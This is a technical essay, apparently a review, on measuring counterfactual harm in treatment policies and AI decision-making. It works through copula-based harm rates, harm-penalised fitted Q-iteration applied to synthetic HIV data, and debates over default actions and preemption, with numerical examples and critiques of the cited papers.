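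Choosing β is a value judgment. Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) study single decisions in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, which shares two authors with Li and colleagues' work. They compare a treatment that benefits 70% of people and harms 20% with one that benefits 40% and harms nobody, and consider the harmless treatment clearly preferable when the stakes are high. If each gain or loss is one unit, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so this preference again requires a β above 0.5. Someone else could reasonably choose a lower β and prefer the first treatment.

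The penalty is the same for small and large losses. Li and colleagues offer a variant that uses the harm size instead of the harm rate, so each unit of loss counts 1 + β times, once in the average and β times in the penalty.

The penalties add up over decisions, so the same total can result from different numbers of people being harmed. With four patients and two visits, an average harm rate of 1/2 could mean that two patients are harmed twice or that all four are harmed once. Discounting also gives later harms less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a harm at the eleventh visit counts about a third as much as the same harm at the first.

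### Linking the two outcomes with a copula

The records don't show how a patient's outcome with surgery is related to the same patient's outcome with medication, so Li and colleagues model this relationship with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one.

All patients in the same state could be ranked by how well they would do with surgery, and again by how well they would do with medication. The records show how outcomes are distributed for each treatment. A copula specifies how the two rankings are related, including how likely a patient near the bottom of one is to be near the top of the other. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (2020) describes using a copula as a general strategy that includes some stricter assumptions as special cases, such as everyone having the same rank in both.

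Li and colleagues use the Gaussian copula, in which a single number ρ between −1 and 1 sets how closely the ranks agree. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under action a, and μ′ and σ′ those under a′. If both outcomes are normally distributed, the difference Y(a) − Y(a′) is normal too. Its mean is μ − μ′, and its standard deviation is

s = √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′).

The harm rate is the share of this distribution that lies below zero:

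HR = Φ((μ′ − μ) / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Li and colleagues present the formula as a consequence of the Gaussian copula, but their derivation also requires the outcomes to be normally distributed. The copula only links the outcomes' ranks, so it can also join two skewed outcomes, whose difference needn't be normal. The formula would not fit a count of symptom-free days that is often 0 or 30.

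Yes-or-no outcomes don't fit it either, but they require fewer assumptions. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that, given the two success rates, the correlation alone determines the joint distribution. The shares of the four types of person must match those rates and add up to one, which leaves only one number unknown. For continuous outcomes, the analyst has to choose the form of the copula as well as ρ.

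### One set of records, many harm rates

Suppose the outcome in some state averages 1.0 with surgery and 0.8 with medication, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The formulas for the harm rate and harm size then give:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Harm rate | Harm size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 42% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 39% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 34% | 0.12 |
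| 0.9 | 0.22 | 19% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

All five rows fit the same records, and the average gain from surgery is 0.2 in each. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) explains the pattern. When the correlation is high, people who do well with one treatment also do well with the other, so nearly everyone gains about the average amount. As the correlation weakens, individual gains spread out and more fall below zero.

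The choice of ρ can change who gets surgery. With β = 1 and no effect on later visits, surgery has an adjusted average of 0.61 if ρ is 0 and 0.81 if ρ is 0.9. Medication has an adjusted average of 0.80 either way, so the doctor should prescribe medication if ρ is 0 and operate if ρ is 0.9.

Varying ρ, as Li and colleagues recommend, is better than relying on one value, but even the full range from −1 to 1 leaves out much of what the records allow. The Makarov bounds give the range over all couplings. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces them to a proof from 1982, and *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) notes that they have an exact formula for normal outcomes. In this example, the bounds put the harm rate between 0 and 84%.

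With medication, 58% of patients have an outcome of 0.9 or less, and with surgery 42% do. So at least 16% must have an outcome of 0.9 or less with medication and more than 0.9 with surgery. Surgery benefits these patients, so it can harm at most 84%, which is the upper figure.

For the harm rate to be that high, most patients would have to lose a little while a few gain a lot. The Gaussian formula can't represent this because it makes the gains symmetric around 0.2, so more than half of the patients must gain. An analyst who varies ρ and reports a harm rate of "at most 42%" has therefore ruled out half of the range by assumption. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* recommends computing assumption-free bounds first and, if they are too wide to be useful, showing how the estimate changes with the assumed correlation. Reporting both would show how much of the answer comes from the copula.

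### When everyone keeps their rank

At the other extreme, ρ = 1 means a patient's rank is the same under both treatments. Chaoge and colleagues build their method on this case. In their model, a patient's outcome is the average outcome for patients with her features and treatment, plus σU, where U is an unmeasured characteristic that stays the same whichever treatment she gets.

Within a group of similar patients, a treatment can then harm some and help others only if the spread of outcomes differs between treatments. If the standard deviations are equal, a treatment that is better on average harms nobody in the group, and one that is worse harms everyone. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.7 with surgery and 0.5 with medication, surgery would harm 16% of patients, all of them at the lower end of both lists.

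Chaoge and colleagues suggest that U could be physical resilience or genetic susceptibility. They concede that the assumption may fail when a treatment introduces mechanisms that are absent without it. Surgery is such a treatment because it can cause wound infections. A patient who gets one could have been among the healthiest on medication, so a correlation of exactly 1 is hard to defend for this choice.

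Even with the right coupling, a policy can exceed its harm limit. In Chaoge and colleagues' main simulations, which followed their model, they limited the estimated harm rate to 3%. The true rates were 5.0% on one benchmark dataset and 5.7% on the other, compared with 13.8% and 9.2% for policies based only on average effects. They attribute the excess to estimation error.

### A loss that no single visit shows

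Per-decision harm can also miss a loss when every potential outcome is known, as it did with Eva, whose stronger drug damaged her kidneys. Suppose another person has an outcome of 5 at each of two visits under the baseline policy. Under the new policy, she gets 6 at the first visit but ends up in a worse state, so she gets 2 at the second visit whatever the doctor does.

| | First visit | Second visit | Total |
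|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline action, in the state she has reached | 5 | 2 | |
| Baseline policy from the start | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Per-decision harm compares the first two rows. The patient does better at the first visit and equally well at the second, so neither decision counts as harmful. Whole-course harm compares the first row with the last, and by that measure she loses 2. Making per-decision harm policy-relative doesn't capture this loss, because the baseline action at the second visit is also evaluated from the worse state.

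Such cases are realistic. *Computer-Aided Drug Design for Immunosuppressive Tumor Microenvironment Reprogramming*, a review of cancer research, notes that an early treatment can change toxicity, resistance and the remaining treatment options. The treatment that produces the strongest immediate response may therefore do less good in the long run.

Li and colleagues' learner takes later states into account, because it maximises a sum over the whole course. If most people in the first state responded like this person, the average total would fall enough for the learner to avoid the new action, unless it discounted the second visit heavily. The problem arises when others gain. Suppose half the people in her state respond as she does, while the new action moves the other half to a better state, where they get 10 at the second visit whatever the doctor does. The average total rises from 10 to 12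 and no decision counts as harmful, so the learner adopts the new action however large β is, and half the people end up worse off.

The definition can also count a worthwhile sacrifice as harm. If an operation lowers a patient's outcome from 5 to 3 at the first visit and raises it from 5 to 9 at the second, her total rises from 10 to 12, but the first decision still counts as harmful. If all patients in her state were like her, a β above 2 would stop the learner from choosing the operation, even though the operation would leave all of them better off.

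The two measures can conflict even when treatment has no effect on later states. The individual outcomes below are invented, but their totals and average harm rates match those in Li and colleagues' example.

| Patient | First visit: medication / surgery | Second visit: medication / surgery | Total, medication twice | Total, surgery twice | Total, surgery then medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
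| 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum | 14 / 18 | 11 / 12 | 25 | 30 | 29 |

Operating at both visits has an average harm rate of 1/2 per visit, but every patient ends up with a higher total than on medication alone, because each gains more at one visit than they lose at the other. Operating only at the first visit halves the average harm rate but leaves patients 1 and 2 with lower totals than on medication alone.

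### What counting by visit makes possible

Per-decision harm has the advantage that an analyst can estimate it from single transitions. Each transition records the state, action and outcome at one visit, along with the next state. Li and colleagues pool these records across patients and visits, so a thousand patients with 20 visits each provide 20,000 records. For each action, the analyst estimates how the average outcome and the spread around it depend on the state, then puts both into the harm formula with a chosen ρ. The next state is used only afterwards, when the learning algorithm calculates the long-run value of each action.

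Counting harm decision by decision couples only two outcomes at one visit, so it doesn't require reconstructing how a patient's whole course would have gone under the baseline. That reconstruction would require assumptions about her later states as well as her outcomes, which the method for sepsis care has to make.

Pooling the visits also requires that the relation between state, action and outcome stay the same over time, and that the state include everything from the patient's past that helps to predict her average outcome. The second condition makes a high ρ harder to justify. People usually argue for a high ρ, as Chaoge and colleagues do for single decisions, on the grounds that a stable personal trait affects the outcome under either treatment. But if such a trait went unrecorded, a bad result at one visit would predict a bad result at the next, which the condition rules out. An analyst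 can add earlier results to the state to capture the trait, but the better the state captures it, the less reason there is to expect a high correlation between the outcomes under the two treatments among patients in the same state.

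## HIV treatment over sixty months: learning a policy with a penalty for harm

An analyst who has chosen a correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments can estimate a harm rate for every visit in the records. Li and colleagues use these rates to learn a policy. They subtract a penalty for harm from each recorded outcome, then run a standard learning algorithm on the altered records. They apply the method mainly to choosing drugs for people with HIV over 60 months.

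### Putting the penalty into the records

The records are altered in four steps:

1. For each action a, regress the outcome on the state, using only the visits at which doctors chose a. This gives the average outcome in each state.
2. Square the difference between each outcome and its predicted average, and regress the squares on the state. This gives the variance.
3. For each visit, put the averages and standard deviations for the action taken and for the reference action into the harm formula, with the chosen correlation ρ.
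4. Subtract β times the resulting harm rate from the recorded outcome.

Suppose a patient received drug B and had an outcome of 5. In her state, B averages 4.5 and the reference drug A averages 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two outcomes have a correlation ρ of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 1, so B's harm rate is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If β is 2, her adjusted outcome is 5 − 0.62 = 4.38. Everyone who receives B in this state receives the same penalty, because nobody can tell which of them B harmed.

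Visits where the patient received A need no penalty. The analyst has to set the harm rate at these visits to zero by hand, because the formula gives one half when the two actions are the same and ρ is below 1.

### Fitted Q-iteration

The next task is to find the policy with the highest discounted total of adjusted outcomes. Li and colleagues use fitted Q-iteration, which estimates a quantity called Q(x, a). This is the expected total for someone who is in state x, gets action a now and gets the best action at every later visit. The best policy chooses the action with the highest Q in each state. Q satisfies the equation

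Q(x, a) = expected value of [adjusted outcome now + γ × highest Q in the next state].

Q appears on both sides of the equation, so the algorithm solves it iteratively. It starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere. In each round, it calculates a target for every record, equal to the adjusted outcome plus γ times the highest current Q value in the patient's next state. It then regresses the targets on the states and actions, and the fitted function becomes the new Q.

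The patient with the adjusted outcome of 4.38 might move to a state where the current Q is 6 for drug B and 4 for drug A. With γ = 0.9, her target would be 4.38 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.78. Suppose another patient who received B in the same starting state has a target of 7.88. If these are the only two such records, the new Q for B in that state is their average, 8.83. If the new Q for A is 9, the policy now assigns A. Without the penalty in this round, the new Q for B would have been 9.45, and the policy would have assigned B.

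Q starts at zero, so it covers one visit after the first round and one more after each further round. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a small neural network for the regression and set γ to 0.9. They train it for 50 passes through the data and update the network that supplies the targets every 10 passes. If each update counts as a round, Q covers only about five visits, which carry 41% of the weight in a long discounted total.

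According to *Incorporating causal factors into reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes in HIV*, Ernst and colleagues had earlier run the algorithm on patients simulated with a mathematical model of HIV and obtained a policy that cycled between the two main classes of drug.

### How far the learned policy can fall short

Li and colleagues bound the regret, which is the difference between the best possible expected total of adjusted outcomes and the learned policy's. With high probability, the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

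| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| 4ε√d / (λ₀(1 − γ)²) | Estimated harm rates |
| 2CdMκ log(n) / (λ₀(1 − γ)³√n) | Regressions in fitted Q-iteration |
| 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)² | Stopping after K rounds |

Here ε is the error in the harm rates, n is the number of records, d is the number of features in the regression and M is the largest possible size of an outcome. C and κ are constants, and a higher κ makes the bound more likely to hold but looser. λ₀ measures how well the records cover combinations of state and action. If doctors almost never gave some drug to some kind of patient, λ₀ is close to zero and the bound is very large.

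Going from 10,000 records to a million cuts the regression error by a factor of between six and seven. More data also reduce ε, but only if the assumed correlation is right. In the earlier surgery example, an analyst who assumes a correlation of 0 when it is really 0.9 overstates the harm rate by 20 points, however many records she has. The proof seems to leave out a factor of β in the ε term, because an error in the harm rate changes the adjusted outcome by β times as much.

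The error from stopping shrinks by 10% per round when γ is 0.9. After five rounds it is still about 118(M + β), although no two policies' totals can differ by more than 20(M + β). The bound is therefore uninformative for a run as short as the one in the experiments. It also assumes that Q is linear in the features, which a neural network's output generally is not.

### From low regret to low excess harm

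A policy can have almost no regret and still do much more harm than the best policy. With β = 1, a policy with a total outcome of 10 and a total harm of 2 has a value of 8, and so does a policy with a total outcome of 8 and no harm. A small error could lead the learner to choose the more harmful policy.

Li and colleagues therefore assume that near-ties are rare. Let Δ(x) be the difference in Q between the best and second-best actions in state x. Their margin condition is that for every t > 0,

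Pr(0 < Δ(x) < t) ≤ C_Δ tᵅ,

where C_Δ and α are constants. A high α means that few states have a close second-best action.

The condition limits how often the learned policy can choose wrongly. Mistakes in states where Δ(x) is at most t are rare, because such states make up a share of at most C_Δ tᵅ. Mistakes in other states cost more than t each. If the regret is at most R, they can make up a share of at most (1 − γ)R/t. Choosing t to balance the two limits gives

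share of wrong choices ≤ (C_Δ + 1) × ((1 − γ)R)^(α/(α+1)).

If C_Δ is 1 and (1 − γ)R is 0.01, at most 20% of choices are wrong when α is 1 and at most 6% when α is 3.

Li and colleagues multiply this share by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9, to get a limit on excess harm. That factor looks too small. Suppose the policy makes a single mistake, at the first visit, that puts the patient in a state where every later decision is harmful. The mistake counts as a share of 0.1, so the limit is 2 units of excess harm, but the later harms alone add up to 9. A factor of 1/(1 − γ)², here 100, would cover this case. Excess harm still goes to zero as the regret does.

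The bound is also relative to the best policy for the chosen β. If β is low, that policy may itself do a lot of harm.

### A penalty as a limit on total harm

Policymakers may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to choose how heavily to penalise it. Li and colleagues show that if a policy maximises total outcome minus β times total harm, and its total harm is δ, then it also has the highest total outcome of any policy with total harm of at most δ. Otherwise, some policy within that limit would have a higher total outcome and so would also do better after the penalty.

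In the example of four patients with two visits each, any β between 0.5 and 2 leads to surgery at the first visit only (without discounting). This policy causes two harmful operations, and it is the best policy when at most two are allowed.

The reverse doesn't always work. Under a limit of three harmful operations, the best policy that treats everyone in a state alike still causes only two, because also operating on everyone at the second visit would raise the total to four. Li and colleagues assume in their proof that the best policy always uses up the limit. It would here if the clinic could choose half of the patients at the second visit by lottery and operate on them, which would bring the expected number of harmful operations to three and the expected total outcome to 29.5.

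The policymaker learns δ only after choosing β and finding the policy, so she may have to try several values of β. Because later harms are discounted, a limit of 1 with γ = 0.9 allows a harm rate of 10% at every visit of a long course, or 100% at the first visit and none afterwards.

### Simulations with 1,000 people

Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 20 visits each and repeated this 100 times. In the linear version, a single number x describes a person's state. The outcome is 0.3 + 0.4x without treatment and 0.3 − 0.2x with it, plus random noise, and treatment raises the next x by 0.3. Harm in these results means the size of the harm, measured against no treatment.

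| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without a penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| Learned with β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| Learned with β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| Learned with β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| Learned with β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Policy that produced the data | 1.249 | 0.133 |
| Random treatment | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A small penalty (β = 0.1) nearly halved harm and barely lowered the outcome. The main text reports this result as the one for β = 0.5, but the supplement's figures show that β = 0.5 lowers the outcome by a quarter. The policy learned at β = 0.9 did worse than random treatment and caused no less harm than the one learned at β = 0.5. In a nonlinear version, a penalty with β = 1 lowered the outcome from 3.780 to 3.393 and harm from 0.096 to 0.036.

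The noise in these simulations is the same whichever action a person gets, so treatment changes the outcome of everyone in a given state by the same amount. This means the simulations lack the problem that the method is meant to solve. In the linear version, treatment harms exactly the people with x above zero. A learner without a penalty still treats some people with x slightly above zero, because treatment improves their later outcomes. The penalty therefore mostly prevents short-term losses that the same people would later make up. Li and colleagues also set ρ to 1, which is correct for these simulations, so the results don't show what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong.

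Another problem with the harm figures is that the printed formula averages the loss that treatment would cause each person at each visit, whether or not the learned policy treats them. The formula could be a misprint, but the supplement gives no other, and the results give some reason to think it isn't one. In the linear version, treating someone can add at most about 0.39 to their later outcomes, so a penalty of 0.5 should stop the learner from treating anyone who would be harmed. If harm were counted only for people the policy treats, it should then be close to zero, but it stays at 0.043. Learning errors could also explain this. If Li and colleagues did use the printed formula, the policies differ in harm only because people reach different states under them.

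### Synthetic patients and four drug choices

The HIV data come from *The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022), which used the records of 8,916 people in EuResist, a large database of HIV treatment, to train two neural networks together. One network learns to produce artificial records while the other learns to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the second can do no better than guess. The resulting dataset has 8,916 synthetic patients with 60 monthly records each.

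Li and colleagues take their outcome from Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection*. When the virus is detectable, the monthly outcome is

−0.7 log(viral load) + 0.6 log(CD4 count) − 0.2 × (number of resistance mutations).

When the virus is undetectable, the viral load term equals 5. CD4 cells are white blood cells, and a low count means a weakened immune system. The synthetic data have no variable for mutations, so the mutation term presumably drops out.

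Li and colleagues divide the base drug combinations into two groups and do the same for an additional class of drugs called NNRTIs, which gives four actions, numbered 0 to 3. They choose action 0 as the reference without explaining why. If their codes follow the order in which Kuo and colleagues list the drugs, action 0 pairs one of three base combinations with nevirapine or efavirenz. Fewer than 10% of the synthetic records include either drug.

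The table gives the estimated outcome of each learned policy, followed by its harm rate relative to action 0:

| Penalty | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 5.324 / 0.122 | 5.317 / 0.126 | 5.701 / 0.130 |
| β = 5 | 5.112 / 0.081 | 5.085 / 0.109 | 5.246 / 0.113 |
| β = 7 | 5.095 / 0.065 | 4.901 / 0.065 | 5.066 / 0.077 |

Without a penalty, the learned policy has an outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. Past practice has an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383, while random choice has an outcome of 3.360 and a harm rate of 0.339. With ρ = 0 and β = 5, the penalty lowers the learned policy's outcome by 16% and its harm rate by 70%. Across the whole table, the penalty lowers the outcome by 6% to 19% and the harm rate by 51% to 76%.

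Li and colleagues report that harm falls by about 70% when β is above 3. This is consistent with the average reduction of 68% across the six results for β = 5 and β = 7, but at β = 5 the reduction is only 58% or 59% unless ρ is 0.

### Weaknesses in the HIV evidence

Synthetic patients can show that a method runs, but they are weak evidence about which drugs to prescribe. Kuo and colleagues compared policies learned from their synthetic HIV data with policies learned from the real data. One drug combination made up 24% of the recommendations from the synthetic data and none of those from the real data. Viral load was the only one of 13 variables that failed their test for matching the real distribution, and its variance did not match either. Viral load is a main part of the outcome, and the harm formula depends on the outcome's variance. The data may also lack important confounders, they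 add, such as whether patients take their drugs. Kuo and colleagues still consider the data useful for developing algorithms, and *Enriching Data Science and Health Care Education* recommends them for training data scientists.

The outcome fits the harm formula badly. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but the outcome jumps by at least 5 when the virus becomes undetectable, so its values are likely to form two clusters. Viral load is also marked as measured in only 21% of months, so most monthly outcomes must rely on filled-in values.

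The estimates of the policies' performance leave out any gain or loss from reaching different states later, although accounting for those effects is the reason for using fitted Q-iteration. Li and colleagues keep the visits at which the recorded action matches the new policy's choice, and weight each visit by the inverse of the probability of that action under past practice. Because the weights apply to single decisions, the estimate keeps the states that patients reached under past practice. The figure of 6.063 is therefore an estimate of the average monthly outcome if the new policy made one decision for each of these patients.

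Such effects matter in HIV because repeated use of the same drugs encourages resistant strains. Parbhoo and colleagues evaluated policies over five years on real patients and found that one trained for immediate success scored 2.15, while a similar one trained for long-term results scored 6.74. But weighting whole courses of treatment requires records that match the new policy every month. If doctors had an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the policy each month, the chance of 60 matches in a row would be about 1.5 in a million.

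The weights may be wrong even for single decisions. Li and colleagues approximate past practice by the overall frequency of each action, and if they use those frequencies as weights, they don't correct for which patients got which drugs. Suppose 90 of 100 healthier patients get a drug and have an outcome of 6, while 10 of 100 sicker patients get it and have an outcome of 2. If everyone got the drug, the average outcome would be 4, but the estimate would be 90% × 6 + 10% × 2 = 5.6. This kind of error might help explain why the learned policy scores almost twice as high as past practice while random choice does as well as the doctors. Li and colleagues report no standard errors for the HIV results and don't mention testing the policies on separate patients.

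The comparison of harm rates is also unreliable. A policy's harm rate should generally change with ρ, but the figures for past practice, random choice and the policy without a penalty are identical for all three values of ρ. The supplement doesn't explain this. Perhaps Li and colleagues calculated these figures once and reused them. If so, at least two of the three columns compare harm rates that rest on different assumptions.

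The figures also suggest that training with the penalty often failed to raise the outcome minus the penalty, as it was meant to. With ρ = 0 and β = 3, this value is 5.324 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96 for the policy that takes harm into account and 6.063 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26 for the one that ignores it. The policy that ignores harm has the higher value in five of the nine settings, including all three with β = 5. However, the learner maximises a discounted total that the estimator doesn't measure, so the table can't establish whether the method worked as intended.

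In the HIV study, Li and colleagues measure harm against action 0 for every patient instead of using their policy-relative measure. Even perfect estimates would therefore not show how many patients would do worse than under their current treatment. If the new policy moves a patient from better drugs to action 0, her loss doesn't count as harm. The harm rate of 0.383 for past practice means that many patients might have done better that month on action 0, which few doctors chose.

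## Drug doses and vehicle control: harm measured against a default policy

Li and colleagues did not explain their choice of reference drug in the HIV study. Richens and colleagues require any question about harm to specify a default, and they calculate harm from a causal model of how each person would respond to every action. Engineers later used the same idea to train simulated vehicles, with emergency braking as the default.

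### Two treatments in a causal model

The model has an equation for the outcome. Its inputs are the action, the person's recorded features and unobserved factors such as genes. Once the analyst has seen the outcome of action a, she works out which values of the unobserved factors fit what happened, and runs the equation again with those values and the default action ā. The harm is

h = expected value of max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}, given what happened,

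where U is the person's utility. The average of h over all outcomes is the harm size, and expected benefit minus harm size is again the gain in expected utility.

In the earlier example of two treatments that both have 80% survival but harm of 0 and 0.1, Richens and colleagues assume three independent factors: half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% resist treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who resist it and aren't robust, and these patients would have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the robust patients who have the allergy, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

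The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that robustness and the allergy are independent. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if no robust patient had the allergy, and it would harm 20% of patients if every patient with the allergy were robust. The survival rates would be the same in all three cases.

### What an agent can't learn from outcomes

A factual objective scores a decision using only the person's features, the action and the outcome. Examples include expected utility and a reward based on doctors' feedback about outcomes. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in the world would make an agent pursuing that objective willing to take a strictly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem requires a default and two other actions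 whose possible utilities overlap.

The proof relies on the coupling being unknown. Suppose the default action and two others, actions 1 and 2, all have the same expected utility. Two worlds can then have identical outcome distributions even though action 1 does more harm than action 2 in one world and less in the other. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it doesn't rule out the more harmful action. An agent that maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm avoids strictly harmful actions in every world, for any λ above zero.

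The theorem applies only narrowly to ordinary expected utility, because an agent that maximises it can be strictly harmful only when two actions tie exactly. The counterfactual agent needs the right causal model, but it can't learn which of the proof's two worlds it is in by retraining, because both produce the same data. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm instead. This keeps the ratio of harm to benefit within the chosen limit, but the bound is the same in both worlds, so the agent can't use it to identify the more harmful action either.

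Penalising risk is a common way to make agents cautious, but it can lead to different choices from penalising harm. In an example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, however large the penalty, because the penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, chooses the $10 if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so penalising harm does not by itself prevent large gambles.

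### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Near-ties are more common than exact ties, and drug doses are a good example. Richens and colleagues use a published model, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials, of how the dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole affects symptoms. They measure utility as improvement on a standard symptom scale and set the default dose to zero.

The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose is 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues emphasise that a suitable lower dose cuts harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. Putting their parameters into their formula shows how large these quantities are:

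| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Harm size (points) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 0.42% |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 0.06% |

Reducing the dose from 19.3 mg to 16.3 mg cuts expected harm by 90%, which is less than 0.005 points per patient, and lowers average improvement by 0.21 points. A doctor should prefer the lower dose only if λ is above about 44. Richens and colleagues defend high values of λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm, but at 19.3 mg the expected benefit is already about 2,000 times the expected harm.

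The harm may be so small because of how the model treats differences between patients. It has a random effect on the response to the drug and a noise term that is the same at every dose, which cancels when the analyst compares two doses for one patient. In a meta-analysis, random effects usually describe differences between trials. If patients vary more than trials do, the drug worsens the condition of more patients than this calculation suggests. The utility also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason to lower a dose.

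### Choosing the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. They argue that the doctor has clearly harmed her, but the formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default.

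Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. Any action does no harm compared with itself, so to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no drug. If the question is whether a doctor harmed a patient by failing to give the required treatment, the default should be that treatment.

In *Quantifying Harm*, the same critics say that a default of no treatment leads to an absurd result: a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so no treatment is preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the hospital's only goal is to minimise harm. If it instead maximises expected utility minus λ times harm, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the hospital withholds treatment only if λ is above 3.

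Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes her utility to be lower than this level and lower than it would otherwise have been. They consider every available alternative, not just one. For the two treatments, they take being cured as the default. The last column of the table follows their definition, and the other columns apply the formula of Richens and colleagues with each option as the default:

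| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 | Default utility: being cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% | 20% |

Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients in the last column because these patients die but would have lived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would usually call treatment 1 less effective for such patients, not harmful.

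The default utility is hard to choose. In another of their examples, Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount. If the default is the utility of having $1, Alice has not harmed Bob, because he ends up with $1. A higher default would count the theft as harm, but that default would have to rise with the amount Alice steals.

Both approaches still require a judgment about what to compare with. For policy learning, a default policy has the practical advantage that an analyst can estimate or simulate its results.

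### Harm that would have happened anyway

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, including 4% who would have died whichever option the doctor chose. *Quantifying Harm* counts these 4% as harmed, but the counterfactual definition doesn't, because no other choice would have saved them.

Philosophers call this problem preemption. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off, yet it seems to have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues solve this with Halpern's definition of causation, which allows some actual facts to be held fixed in the comparison. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

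Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out some of an action's effects. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and find that the robbery harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose which effects to ignore, and so tailor the result.

The reply is that a single rule for all cases gives wrong answers. In an example by Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer stays on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter would fire if the officer attempted a rescue, and a second fires because the officer does not attempt one. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so Halpern's definition implies that the officer harmed him. That seems wrong, since no rescue could have succeeded.

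The right answer may depend on the purpose. A court assigning blame has reason to care that a drug killed a patient who was about to die of something else. A health authority comparing two policies wants to know whether patients would be better off under one of them, and the plain counterfactual comparison is enough for that.

### Adding up harm over many people

Richens and colleagues add up expected harm over individuals. *Quantifying Harm* objects that the sum ignores who suffers. If two policies each harm 1,000 of 100,000 people by the same amount, but one harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority, most people would judge them differently. The paper proposes adding a fixed penalty to the total if the average harm in any group on a predefined list is much higher than in the population. A listed group can be a single person.

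It also proposes weighting probabilities, because people don't treat small risks in proportion to their size. In its example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves this risk. Most drivers prefer the higher speed even when they know the figures. A weighting function that sets such small risks to zero reproduces their preference.

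Richens and colleagues reply that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically. A weight that describes how individuals feel may also be a bad guide for policy. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would have about 500 more fatal accidents, and a manufacturer using this weight would count none of them. The paper itself acknowledges that policymakers have to balance what people prefer against what they ought to prefer.

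### Charging a vehicle only for avoidable violations

Whether a self-driving car harms its passenger also depends on the default policy used for comparison. In the main example of Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If it had done nothing, he would have been injured much more severely. Bob says that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. So the car helped Bob if the default is to do nothing, but harmed him if the default is to alert him and he could in fact have swerved safely.

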